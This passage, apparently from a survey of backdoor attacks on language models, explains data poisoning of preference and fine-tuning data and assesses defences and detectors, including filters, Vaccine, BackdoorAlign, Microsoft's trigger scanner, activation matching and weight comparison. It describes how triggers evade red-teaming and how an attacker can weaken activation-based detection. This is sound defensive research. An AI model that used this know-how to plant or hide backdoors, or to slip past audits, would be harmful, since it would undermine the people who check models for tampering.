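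Harmful content doesn't help identify poisoned examples in preference data. Rando and Tramèr note that developers deliberately collect harmful prompts so that the model can learn which answers to avoid. A poisoned comparison can differ from an honest one only in having a trigger and a reversed preference.

Even reading every training document may not reveal the trigger. Souly and colleagues cite work by Bouaziz and colleagues in which a model learned a response to a secret prompt that never appeared in its training data.

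### Text that looks unusual

Some filters measure perplexity and discard documents whose text is too improbable. A trigger made of rare words or random characters can raise a document's perplexity. The gibberish in the 250-document experiments would probably have stood out too, so those experiments don't show that a developer who was looking for the 250 documents would miss them.

A trigger that is an ordinary phrase, a date or a topic may not raise perplexity. The attacker's answers can also look normal. Li and colleagues describe an attack called AutoPoison, in which a language model writes the poisoned answers. This makes them fluent, predictable and hard for human reviewers to spot.

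Quality filters, which judge whether an answer suits the request, can work where perplexity filters fail. Filtering the training data by quality removed most of the poison in one attack that the survey covers, where the trigger was a topic and the poisoned answers were biased or contained unwanted code. A safety backdoor might be harder to catch this way, because a detailed answer to a harmful request can be very good by every standard except safety.

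### Traces in the model's activations

A developer can also train a model on the suspect data and then look for examples that the model processes in an unusual way. Tran, Li and Madry proposed one such method, spectral signatures, in 2018. It records the activations h for each example in a group, subtracts the group's average h̄, and finds the direction v in which the activations vary most. Each example then gets an outlier score:

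s = ((h − h̄) · v)²

The developer removes the highest-scoring examples and retrains the model. The method relies on poisoned examples sharing a feature that the model has learned to use, because that feature moves their activations in a common direction. With enough poisoned examples, that direction dominates the variation in the group.

This signal fades quickly as the poison becomes rarer. If a fraction π of the examples is poisoned and lies a distance d from the rest, the poison adds π(1 − π)d² to the variance in that direction. The added variance equals the natural variance σ² when d = σ ÷ √(π(1 − π)). That distance is a plausible 3.3 standard deviations or so for 100 poisoned examples in a fine-tuning set of 1,000, but an implausible 630 or so for 250 poisoned documents among 100 million.

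Activation clustering uses the same recordings. It takes the examples that a classifier gives the same label, splits them into two clusters, and checks whether one is suspiciously small or distinct. Poisoned examples may form their own cluster because the classifier relies on the trigger in them rather than on their content. Language models have no such labels, so the developer has to decide what to group, such as all the harmful requests that received an answer. If poisoned examples are rare, the two clusters may instead separate long texts from short ones or English from French.

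The backdoors that best survived re-alignment in Cao and colleagues' tests might be easier to find this way, because their triggered requests produced such distinctive activations. An attacker might therefore have to choose between persistence and concealment, though Cao and colleagues didn't test this. Li and colleagues describe an attack called EmbedX that keeps the statistics of poisoned samples close to those of clean ones in every layer, but it requires control of the training process, which a data supplier doesn't have.

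### What a small error rate costs

If a collection has 250 poisoned documents and 100 million clean ones, a filter that catches all the poisoned documents and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the clean ones would discard 100,000 clean documents. Only about one flagged document in 400 would be poisoned.

The developer loses a thousandth of its data, which is easily acceptable by volume because ordinary quality filters already discard far more. In Graf and colleagues' simulation, those filters removed about 94% of the comments that reached them. Which documents are lost matters more than how many. A filter for unusual text will tend to flag dialects, rare languages, poetry and computer code, so a loss of 0.1% overall could be a large share of what the model would have learned about a small language. A developer should check which documents the filter removes before accepting it.

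Human review of the flagged documents would preserve more clean text than automatic removal. At one minute each, the 100,250 documents would take one person about 1,670 hours, or 42 working weeks. A large developer could pay for this, but it would only help if reviewers can recognise poison. The number of false alarms also grows with the dataset, even though an attacker may not need more poisoned documents. With 10 billion clean documents, the same filter would wrongly flag 10 million, which would take one person more than 80 years to review. Removing them automatically would still discard only 0.1% of the clean data.

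A real filter would also miss some poison. In the gibberish experiments, 250 documents worked and 100 didn't, so a filter would have to catch at least 60% of the 250 to leave a number that failed. An attacker can respond by publishing more. If the filter catches 90%, the attacker needs ten times as many documents, which raises Graf and colleagues' estimate of roughly 190,000 comment attempts to 1.9 million. The filter doesn't rule the attack out, but it is still worth having because it makes the attack slower and more conspicuous.

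Fine-tuning datasets allow much stricter filtering. Wrongly flagging 5% of 1,000 examples leaves 50 for somebody to read, which takes less than an hour.

### Separating the people who write and rank

Rando and Tramèr suggest a simple protection for preference data, in which one annotator writes the prompt and another ranks the answers. In the public Anthropic dataset they used, one person did both. The dataset's developers had obtained good results that way and didn't explore separating the two tasks. Rando and Tramèr didn't test the separation either, but the reasoning behind it is straightforward.

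The attack needs the trigger and the wrong ranking in the same comparison, so someone working alone can't produce a complete poisoned example if different people write the prompts and rank the answers. A malicious writer can insert the trigger, but an honest ranker then marks the safer answer as better, which trains the reward model to ignore the trigger. The ranker may also notice the odd string and report it. A malicious ranker can reverse preferences, but only on prompts that other people wrote, which don't contain the trigger.

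If different annotators write the prompts and label the responses, attackers working together can still poison the data, but they need many more people. If they make up a fraction f of the annotators and the developer assigns both jobs at random, they control both the prompt and the label in f² of the comparisons. At 5% of the workforce, they would control both in 0.25% of comparisons instead of 5%. To reach the 5% poisoning rate at which Rando and Tramèr's attack worked, they would need about 22% of the annotators.

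This protection fails if one person holds many accounts, or if a single malicious contractor supplies both groups. It also does little against a ranker whose trigger is a topic that already occurs in other people's prompts. It is hard to apply to feedback from a public chatbot, where the same user writes the prompt and rates the reply, unless the developer has someone else re-rate the reply.

### Hardening the alignment in advance

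If poison gets through, the developer can still try to make training less sensitive to it. Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) found that when a customer's file contained harmful examples, fine-tuning shifted the model's activations on its original safety data, and that the shift grew with the share of harmful examples. They proposed *Vaccine*, a defence applied during safety alignment, before any customer fine-tunes the model. It trains the model to keep giving safe answers even when those activations are disturbed.

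Each training step has four parts:

1. The model processes a batch of harmful requests paired with safe answers, and the method calculates how a change in each layer's activations would affect the loss, meaning the model's error on the safe answers.
2. For each layer, the method computes the small disturbance that would increase this loss the most.
3. The model processes the same batch again with the disturbances added.
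4. The method updates the weights to make the safe answers more likely despite the disturbances.

The disturbance for layer l is

ε_l = ρ × g_l ÷ ‖g‖

Here g_l is the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's activations, ‖g‖ is the length of all the layers' gradients combined, and ρ sets the total size of the disturbance. If a model had two layers with gradients of length 3 and 4, ‖g‖ would be 5. With ρ = 2, the disturbances would have lengths 1.2 and 1.6, so the more sensitive layer would get the larger one.

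The table shows the share of answers to harmful requests that a moderation model judged unsafe after Llama-2-7B was fine-tuned on 1,000 examples for a sentiment classification task.

| Harmful share of the uploaded data | 0% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alignment | 48.6% | 49.8% | 52.6% | 55.2% | 60.0% |
| Vaccine | 42.4% | 42.2% | 42.8% | 48.2% | 56.6% |

Vaccine lowered the rate of unsafe answers by up to 9.8 percentage points, but by only 3.4 points when a fifth of the data was harmful. The rate remained high throughout. Even with no harmful examples in the upload, the Vaccine model gave unsafe answers 42.4% of the time, so the experiment started from much weaker alignment than a commercial chatbot has. Increasing the size of the disturbance, ρ, from 0.01 to 10 lowered the rate of unsafe answers from 54.4% to 44.2%, but it also reduced accuracy on the customer's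 task from 94.4% to 89%.

Processing every batch twice roughly doubled the training time. The developer does this extra training only once, however many customers later fine-tune the model. A successor, *Targeted Vaccine* (2024), disturbs only selected layers to save memory.

All the harmful data in these experiments was overt. A safety backdoor might evade Vaccine because it stays hidden only if the model still refuses harmful requests without the trigger. The attacker therefore doesn't need to shift the activations for those requests, and Vaccine never trains on requests that contain the trigger.

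### Planting a secret safety cue

BackdoorAlign uses a backdoor as a defence. Wang, Li and colleagues designed it for companies that fine-tune models for customers and then host the results (*Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment*, 2024). *Backdoor4Good* (2026) is a benchmark for such beneficial uses of backdoors.

The provider writes a small set of harmful questions paired with refusals. The team used 11, one for each category in a safety test. The provider then generates a secret cue of 150 random tokens, puts it at the start of each example's system prompt, and fine-tunes the model on these examples together with the customer's file. Because only the provider's examples contain the cue, the model learns to associate it with refusing. Once the model is in service, the provider silently adds the cue to every conversation.

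The table gives the share of harmful requests that the model didn't refuse. In the first two rows, the customer's file contained 100 harmful examples and nothing else. In the other two, it also contained 1,000 examples of an ordinary task.

| Model and customer's data | Original model | No defence | 11 safety examples without a cue | BackdoorAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, harmful only | 3.3% | 94.9% | 34.9% | 3.6% |
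| GPT-3.5 Turbo, harmful only | 5.5% | 75.6% | 60.0% | 14.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, with dialogue summaries | 3.3% | 72.0% | 22.6% | 10.6% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, with database queries | 3.3% | 55.6% | 14.6% | 6.9% |

Much of the effect came from the cue. When the team left it out of conversations with the first Llama model, the rate rose from 3.6% to 26.2%. Adding the cue to a model that had never trained on it barely helped, leaving the rate at 33.1%. Performance on the customers' tasks fell only slightly.

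BackdoorAlign depends on the provider controlling both training and use. It can't protect an open-weight model, because whoever runs the model can omit the cue. A customer who learned the cue could also train against it, which is why BackdoorAlign uses random tokens instead of a meaningful sentence.

These experiments, too, used only overt harmful fine-tuning. With a triggered backdoor, a harmful request could contain both the attacker's trigger, which would push the model to comply, and the provider's cue, which would push it to refuse. The model would not have seen that combination in either the attacker's or the provider's training examples. A provider could find out whether the trigger or the cue usually has the stronger effect by planting backdoors in test models, but Wang and colleagues didn't try this.

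### Later tests of training defences

Methods that harden alignment in advance have done poorly in tests from 2026. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), models with different defences all refused every harmful prompt before an attack. After fine-tuning on poisoned data, the model with Vaccine refused 30%. The model with Booster, a later method that tries to slow down how fast a model learns from harmful data, refused 50%, and the model with both refused only 20%. The combined model's answers had the lowest (safest) OpenAI moderation score, but Booster alone did best on a separate harm score. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compared its own method, PATCHER, with the best of eight strengths of Vaccine, and PATCHER had a much lower attack success rate on all three benchmarks. Papers still often use Vaccine for comparison, including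 *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (November 2026).

In the broadest test, *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences, and tried 40 configurations of each attack on each model. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Every model scored above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1 under the most effective attack against it. None of the five defended models used Vaccine, but their defences act at the same stage. Hossain and colleagues also cite a review which found that developers of such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful training, whereas the best result in independent tests was several hundred.

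That is a harsher test than a fine-tuning service faces, because someone with the weights can try any settings, unlike a customer of the service. The test also provides little evidence about hidden backdoors. One of the nine attacks taught the model a trigger, but the team trained the model only on harmful data and didn't try to keep it safe when the trigger was absent.

Li and colleagues tested Vaccine and BackdoorAlign against a triggered backdoor, although not one that removes refusals. They applied each defence to small base models, then planted the backdoor by editing the weights. The trigger was meant to make the model choose a particular label when classifying the sentiment of a text (two labels) or the topic of a news article (four labels).

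| Model and task | Accuracy without defence or trigger | Attack success, no defence | With Vaccine | With BackdoorAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion, sentiment | 61.7% | 20.7% | 40.0% | 3.8% |
| Llama, 1 billion, news | 28.7% | 0% | 12.5% | 18.5% |
| Llama, 3 billion, sentiment | 49.9% | 1.7% | 19.0% | 0.3% |
| Llama, 3 billion, news | 32.3% | 40.0% | 9.5% | 0% |
| Qwen, 4 billion, sentiment | 81.9% | 10.9% | 3.6% | 6.8% |
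| Qwen, 4 billion, news | 51.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Vaccine made the attack more successful in three of the six cases and less successful in two. BackdoorAlign did better, but removing its secret cue changed the results by less than four percentage points, so Li and colleagues attribute most of the protection to the extra training. These results are weak evidence either way, because most of the Llama models did little better than guessing, which would score about 50% on sentiment and 25% on news. Only Qwen did the tasks reasonably well, and the attack hardly worked on it even without a defence.

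The survey team also tested Obliviate, a method Kim and colleagues designed for triggered backdoors. It is meant for users who download an already backdoored model and train only a small set of added weights. During that training, Obliviate strengthens the added weights and penalises the model for concentrating too heavily on any one piece of the input, such as a trigger. In eight tests on RoBERTa, a small model used here to classify text, the attacks succeeded almost every time without the defence. With it, their success rate ranged from 4% to 43% for one common kind of added weights and from 10% to 100% for another. RoBERTa doesn't hold conversations or refuse requests, so it is unclear whether the method would work on a safety backdoor.

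## Can a finished model be shown to contain a backdoor?

A company that downloads a finished model is too late to filter the training data or harden the alignment. It can still prompt the model, read its activations and compare its weights with those of another copy. Researchers have found many backdoors this way, but mostly in small models and often in ones they had backdoored themselves. Finding no backdoor is also weaker evidence that the model is clean than it seems.

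### Why red-teaming seldom finds a trigger

Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its weaknesses before somebody else does. Testers usually improve a prompt step by step, and if the model answers half of a harmful request, they know they are getting closer. A precise trigger gives them no such feedback, because a prompt that almost matches it produces an ordinary refusal.

Finding a trigger by blind guessing would take far too long. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000⁵, or about 3.4 × 10²², possible five-token triggers. Trying them all at a million guesses a second would take about a billion years.

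Some backdoors are easier to find because they respond to fragments of the trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted the same short trigger in several models and then tried random subsets of its tokens. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, so a tester could have found it by trying each token in the vocabulary. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct often responded to three of the trigger's five tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less responsive to fragments. The researchers found no clear link between responsiveness to fragments and model size or fine-tuning method, so a tester can't tell in advance how close a guess has to be.

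Red-teamers who hit a trigger may mistake it for an ordinary jailbreak, and the developer may just train the model to refuse that prompt.

### Making the model leak its own poison

Language models memorise parts of their training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more often and more accurately than clean ones, and built a scanner for Microsoft that uses this to recover the trigger. The scanner needs no further training and no knowledge of what the attacker wanted. It works in four steps:

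1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, leaves out the message, and lets the model write. It does this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token. Depending on the model and the backdoor, 42% to 95% of the resulting texts contained the trigger.
2. It looks for character sequences that recur across these texts, much as biologists look for recurring patterns in DNA. It groups similar texts, keeps the sequences that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. Only the strings from the largest group go on to the next step.
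3. It cuts these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each candidate in front of a few prompts, and scores how the model reacts. It keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.
4. It puts those ten in front of more prompts and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers enough to count as a working trigger.

The score in the third step is

L(x) = average over prompts p of [γ A(x, p) + δ H(x, p) + ζ D(x, p)]

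Here x is the candidate, and γ, δ and ζ set how much each part counts.

A measures attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens drew on one another, but the rest of the prompt drew on them very little, so A is low for a real trigger. This fits Cao and colleagues' finding that requests with a persistent trigger produced activations much like those for the trigger alone.

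H measures entropy, or how unpredictable the model's next token is. Entropy is 3 bits if eight tokens are equally likely and 0 if one token is certain. A trigger that always produces the same response brings the entropy close to zero. The scanner adds penalties to this term to avoid picking strings that merely make the model stop writing or repeat one token.

D is the average log-probability of the model's normal answer when the candidate is in the prompt, scaled by vocabulary size. D falls as the normal answer becomes less likely.

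The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In most of them, the trigger made the model repeat a fixed hostile sentence. The scanner flagged these models if a candidate trigger changed the similarity of the model's answers to 24 unrelated questions by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the others, the trigger made the model write insecure code, and the scanner flagged a model if a candidate trigger more than doubled the share of vulnerable code.

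| Triggered behaviour | Model | Backdoored versions | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | Gemma, 270 million | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed sentence | Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed sentence | Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed sentence | Two models from Hugging Face, 7 and 13 billion | 2 | 2 |
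| **Fixed sentence** | **All** | **41** | **36 (87.8%)** |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 3 | 2 |
| **Insecure code** | **All** | **6** | **5 (83.3%)** |

The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models. The team used only the fixed-sentence test on them, so the false-positive rate for insecure code was not measured. Even for the fixed sentence, 13 models are too few to establish a low rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of clean models would pass 13 in a row about 5% of the time. One clean Llama-2 model also came close to the threshold. Scanning every public repository on Hugging Face with a false-positive rate of 1% would produce over 30,000 false alarms.

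In three of the six misses, the scanner ranked pieces of the attacker's fixed sentence above the trigger. In the other three, the trigger had already dropped out during the search for recurring strings. In two of the Llama models, the scanner found strings that barely resembled the trigger but still produced the hostile sentence every time, so it didn't always have to recover the trigger accurately.

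The scanner also did better than two other recent detectors. On the 12 Llama models with the fixed sentence, it detected 83% of the backdoors, compared with 77% for BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the attacker's fixed output. ICLScan detected 42%, even though the team gave it the exact sentence to look for.

The tests favoured the scanner in one respect. Half of the roughly 2,600 training examples for the fixed-sentence backdoor contained the trigger, always followed by the same answer. Souly and colleagues planted a working safety backdoor with 100 poisoned examples, which gives a model far less repeated text to memorise.

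Neither test backdoor removed a model's refusals, and the scanner would probably need changes to find one that does. The trigger of a safety backdoor may have little effect on an ordinary question, so the defender would have to score candidates on harmful requests. A model normally refuses these, and refusals tend to be formulaic while real answers vary. The trigger might therefore raise the entropy, whereas the scanner looks for a drop. The final check would be simpler, because the defender could count the harmful requests that the model refuses without the candidate and answers with it. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that defenders could design final checks for other behaviours, but they didn't test one for refusals.

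Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using its scanner alongside other defences. The scanner works best on triggers that lead to a fixed response, and it can miss others, such as triggers an owner plants to identify copies of a model. It also needs the model's files, so a business that pays for a hosted model can't run the scanner on it.

### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

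*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) proposes a method that doesn't rely on the suspect model having memorised its poisoned training data. The defender takes a public model they believe is clean, called the anchor, and fine-tunes it to reproduce the suspect's activations on ordinary prompts. The team used 3,000 to 30,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

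The imitation model is trained on ordinary prompts, which almost never contain the trigger, so it learns how the suspect model normally processes text but does not learn the backdoor. The defender then gives both models a wide range of other prompts and looks for those on which they still differ. The backdoor's separation from normal processing, which helps it survive safety retraining, also makes it easier to detect with this method.

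The fine-tuning minimises this loss:

Loss(θ) = (1 ÷ N) Σₓ Σₗ ‖rₗ(x) − sₗ(x)‖²

The sums run over the N training prompts x and the layers l. The suspect's activations at layer l are sₗ, and the imitation's are rₗ, which depend on the imitation's weights θ. The suspect's weights stay fixed. In practice, the team also divides each layer's term by the size of the suspect's activations at that layer, because activations grow in later layers and those layers would otherwise dominate the loss.

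After training, each new prompt gets two scores:

- Distance score = Σₗ ‖rₗ(x) − sₗ(x)‖
- Direction score = Σₗ (1 − cos(rₗ(x), sₗ(x)))

Suppose each model has two layers with two activations each. For a question about train times, the suspect's activations are (3, 4) and (8, 6), and the imitation's are (3, 4.4) and (8.6, 6). The gaps are 0.4 and 0.6, so the distance score is 1.0. For a prompt related to the trigger, the suspect's activations are (4, 3) and (6, 8), and the imitation's are (3, 4) and (8, 6). The gaps are about 1.41 and 2.83, so the distance score is 4.24. The cosine similarity is 0.96 in each layer, so the direction score is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08.

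To judge whether a score is unusual, the defender converts it to a z-score by subtracting the average score for harmless prompts and dividing by the standard deviation of those scores. If harmless prompts average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.4, the question about trains has a z-score of 0 and the other prompt has a z-score of 8.1.

The team tested the method on 518 groups of ten prompts, which they generated with Claude Opus 4.7 without telling it about any backdoor. For each suspect, they ranked the groups by score and measured the ranking with nDCG, which rewards putting relevant groups near the top:

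DCG = Σᵢ relᵢ ÷ log₂(i + 1)

Here relᵢ is Claude's rating, from 0 to 10, of how relevant the group in position i is to the backdoor. Dividing DCG by its value for the best possible order gives nDCG. If only one group is relevant, nDCG is 1 when that group comes first and 0.5 when it comes third.

Three of the suspect models came from third parties and had jailbreak backdoors. One came from Zeng and colleagues. The other two came from a public detection competition, whose organisers had poisoned the preference data using Rando and Tramèr's attack.

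| Suspect | nDCG, random order | nDCG, distance score | nDCG, direction score | nDCG of top ten, distance score | z-score with the trigger | z-score for near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues' model | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 205 | 33 |
| Competition model 3 | 0.31 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 65 | 8 |
| Competition model 5 | 0.31 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 95 | 6 |

The z-scores in the last two columns use the direction score. They are very high when the trigger is present, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't calculate them. The rankings are closer to what a defender would see.

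For the competition models, the top groups were harmful requests, including ones for help with explosives and cyberattacks. This suggests that somebody altered the models' refusals, but it doesn't help identify the trigger, because the trigger was an arbitrary string with no related prompts to test. In Zeng and colleagues' model, the trigger consisted of lines of old verse. A group of jailbreak requests written in an archaic style had a z-score of 6.4 on that model, even though the prompts didn't activate the backdoor, and an auditor could have followed that clue towards the trigger. However, the researchers acknowledge that they deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, so a completely independent set of prompts might have worked less well.

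The competition results may also have an innocent explanation. The anchor was Meta's Llama-2 chat model, which shares a base model with the suspects but had separate safety training. Two such models would probably differ on harmful requests even if neither had a backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues argue that the differences were too concentrated on those requests to be ordinary, but they have no formal way to distinguish the two explanations. Their main results can't provide a false-positive rate because every suspect had some unusual behaviour. Testing clean models with independent safety training would show how often the method raises a false alarm.

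A high score doesn't show malicious intent either. When the team tested the official version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the highest-ranking group was about politically sensitive subjects in China. A comparable test on Llama-2 showed no such effect. Qwen's later training had changed how it processed those subjects, but the test can't show whether anyone wanted to hide the change.

The method also works best when the anchor is a clean relative of the suspect model. Using a Llama anchor for two backdoored Qwen models lowered nDCG from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48. A random order would score about 0.28. Almost no relevant groups remained in the top ten. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and each audit required fine-tuning a full model.

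### When the attacker knows about the matching

Haselhorst and colleagues also tested the method against an attacker who knows it and trains the backdoored model to keep its activations close to the anchor's. They used one of their own backdoors, which makes a model reply with a villain's quotation when a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter. Without the added objective, the backdoor worked every time, and the group of prompts about Harry Potter ranked first out of 518. In six versions trained with it, the backdoor worked 13% to 48% of the time and was also activated by 2% to 13% of inputs that shouldn't have triggered it. The Harry Potter group ranked between 9th and 86th in these versions.

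The researchers conclude that an attacker can't suppress the signal without disabling the backdoor. Their figures support a weaker conclusion, that suppressing the signal made the backdoor much less reliable. In one version, the relevant group ranked 31st and the backdoor still worked 48% of the time. An auditor who read only the top ten groups would have missed the signal in five of the six versions.

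The same backdoor was also hard to find through leaked text. The team let the model write 512 short texts without a user's message, and only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of a Harry Potter book, and it wouldn't have activated the backdoor. This question had the second-highest distance score of the 512, so activation matching could help an auditor find a rare clue in a large sample.

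This wasn't a full test of Microsoft's scanner, which uses many more sampling settings and then searches for recurring strings. The trigger also appeared in about 5% of the fine-tuning examples, compared with half in Microsoft's experiment. It was an attitude that users can express in many ways, so the model had no fixed string to memorise. Still, the result suggests that defenders can't rely on a backdoored model to leak its poisoned training data.

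### Recognising the triggered state

A defender can also look for signs in the activations that a backdoor has just become active. The simplest tool is a linear probe, a classifier that calculates

score = w · h + b

and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. Here h is the model's activations, w is a direction learned from labelled examples, and b is a constant. Haselhorst and colleagues describe work from 2024 by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which probes built from generic pairs of contrasting examples predicted when a backdoored model was about to misbehave.

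A probe like this can be useful while the model is in service, because an attacker has to use the trigger eventually. The operator doesn't need to know the trigger in advance if the probe can detect its effect. The probe is much less useful for an audit before release, because it has nothing to detect if none of the auditor's prompts contains the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues reject probes for their scanner because a defender rarely has prompts that activate the backdoor.

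Sparse autoencoders allow a more detailed search. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to express a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + Σⱼ cⱼ dⱼ

Each dⱼ is a fixed direction that represents one feature, and cⱼ measures how strongly that feature is active on the current input. Almost all the cⱼ are zero. Researchers hope individual features will correspond to things people can recognise, such as a language, a topic or a trigger.

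Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, tested this on Gaperon, a family of English and French models whose developers had planted harmless backdoors. The triggers make the models continue an English text in French or German. The team looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary text or translation requests. They measured this with the F1 score:

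F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In the 8-billion-parameter model, some features reached an F1 score of 1 in the test, which means that every alarm was correct (100% precision) and every triggered input raised one (100% recall). The results were best when the team raised the share of triggered examples in the autoencoder's training text from about 0.02% to 1%.

In several parts of the network, the team found features that detected the trigger almost perfectly, but switching off those in the attention and feed-forward parts hardly affected the output. Features in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its result, had much more influence. Switching off selected ones cut the share of triggered prompts that continued in French from 82% to 3%. In a similar test for German, the share fell from 92% to zero. A feature can therefore be useful for detecting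 a trigger even if deleting the feature wouldn't remove the backdoor.

The team then tried something closer to a blind audit by training autoencoders on text with the triggers removed. At one layer, the best features still reached F1 scores of 82% for French and 91% for German. But the team identified those features by testing them on triggered prompts. A real auditor would have tens of thousands of features and no triggered prompts to show which ones mattered. Antoun and colleagues likewise conclude that tracing the path from trigger to behaviour still requires examples that contain the trigger.

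Looking only for the eventual behaviour may not be enough to find a backdoor. Earlier research on the same models found that the French trigger's signal passes through the middle layers in a form that ordinary language probes miss, before the final layer turns it into French. By analogy, a probe trained on harmful answers might miss a safety backdoor until the model is about to start writing, though we can't tell from a language-switching backdoor whether this would happen with refusals. The team also couldn't train reliable autoencoders for the 24-billion-parameter version of Gaperon, so it is unclear how well the method extends to larger models.

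False alarms are a problem in everyday use, as they are in filtering training data. A detector with a 0.1% false-positive rate would raise about 80 false alarms a day on an assistant that handles 80,000 conversations a day, while the real trigger might appear once a year or never. Staff could review that many conversations, but they would have little reason to keep taking the alarms seriously.

### Comparing the weights with the original

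If a clean original exists, the defender can check the weights directly for changes. This was Microsoft's main recommendation after its Lazarus demonstration. Microsoft reports in *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (10 November 2026) that editing fewer than ten neurons was enough to plant a backdoor in a capable agent model. For comparison, Llama-3.1-8B has about 460,000 neurons in its feed-forward layers. The trigger made the agent run an attacker's command, so this was another test that didn't involve refusals.

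Microsoft found that advanced AI agents could spot the unusual weights when asked to inspect a model. An agent also helped develop the attack. According to ITPro, Microsoft credits Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Opus 4.5, with discovering most of the threat on its own.

Kevin Kirkwood of Exabeam told ITPro that the company had published no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs for the auditing agents. He also said that catching experimental edits doesn't show that the agents would catch an attacker who designs a backdoor to evade them. Both objections are fair. An agent that examines one file has to decide what counts as unusual, and clean models may also contain strange-looking neurons.

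The comparison is much easier with the original weights. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a principal researcher at Microsoft, says that reliable detection requires them, as quoted in Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*. If the file is supposed to be an exact copy, the defender only has to compare cryptographic hashes, and any mismatch needs an explanation. If a supplier has fine-tuned the model, most weights may differ, and the defender has to look at how the changes are distributed. One simple measure for each neuron i is

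relative change = ‖wᵢ − uᵢ‖ ÷ ‖uᵢ‖

where wᵢ is the neuron's weights in the suspect and uᵢ is its weights in the original. Legitimate fine-tuning tends to change weights broadly, whereas implanted neurons involve large changes to a few sets of weights, Help Net Security reports. If nearly all neurons have changed by about 1% and eight have changed by 300%, those eight deserve a closer look.

This comparison works well for detecting edits that an insider or intruder makes to a stored model, but far less well against poisoned fine-tuning data, because training on poisoned examples can also change the weights broadly. A backdoor can therefore be present even when the distribution of changes is smooth, and a large total difference does not indicate one.

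Comparing a model with its official release cannot reveal a backdoor that was already in that release, whether the developer put it there or the model acquired it from poisoned training data.

### What a clean result proves

Each method makes different assumptions about the backdoor, and a negative result is only as good as those assumptions.

| Method | What the defender needs | What the method assumes | What a negative result shows |
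|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | The model's answers | A tester will come close enough to the trigger | The model behaved safely on the prompts tested |
| Microsoft's scanner | The weights | The model will leak a recurring trigger string, and the final test measures the right behaviour | None of the recovered strings had the expected effect |
| Activation matching | The weights and a clean, preferably related model | The prompts include some that are related to the trigger or the hidden behaviour | None of the tested groups stood out |
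| Probe or sparse autoencoder | Activations and suitable examples | The triggered state resembles those examples | The inputs seen so far didn't produce the expected pattern |
| Weight comparison | The suspect's weights and the original's | The original is clean, and tampering leaves a distinctive change | Nobody altered the file, or any changes look like ordinary fine-tuning |

A negative result can lower the probability of a backdoor without reducing it to zero. If π is the probability before the scan, d is the share of backdoors that the scan detects and f is its false-positive rate, the probability after a clean result is

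π(1 − d) ÷ [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 1% chance that a model has a backdoor. With the 87.8% detection rate and zero false positives from Microsoft's fixed-sentence test, a clean scan lowers the probability to about 0.12%. But the scanner may not recognise every kind of backdoor. If half of the backdoors attackers use are of kinds it cannot detect, its overall detection rate is 43.9%, and a clean scan lowers the probability only to about 0.56%. Nobody knows the detection rate for real attacks, because there are no confirmed cases to test the scanner on.

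Using several methods helps if they miss different backdoors. Activation matching can find a topic that the model never leaked, and a weight comparison can expose an edit that leaves no poisoned text to memorise. Even together, the methods are most likely to miss a backdoor when there is no clean original to compare against and the trigger is an arbitrary string that the model hasn't memorised. Papailiopoulos writes that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". For some kinds of model, researchers have proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that an attacker can plant backdoors no efficient test will find.

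A positive result can be much more conclusive. If a scan recovers a string that makes the model answer requests it otherwise refuses, anyone with the model can repeat the test. The string might still be an ordinary jailbreak prompt, so the defender can also try it on a clean earlier version of the model. If it has no effect there, some later change to the weights made the model susceptible to it.

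## Can a backdoor be removed without knowing its trigger?

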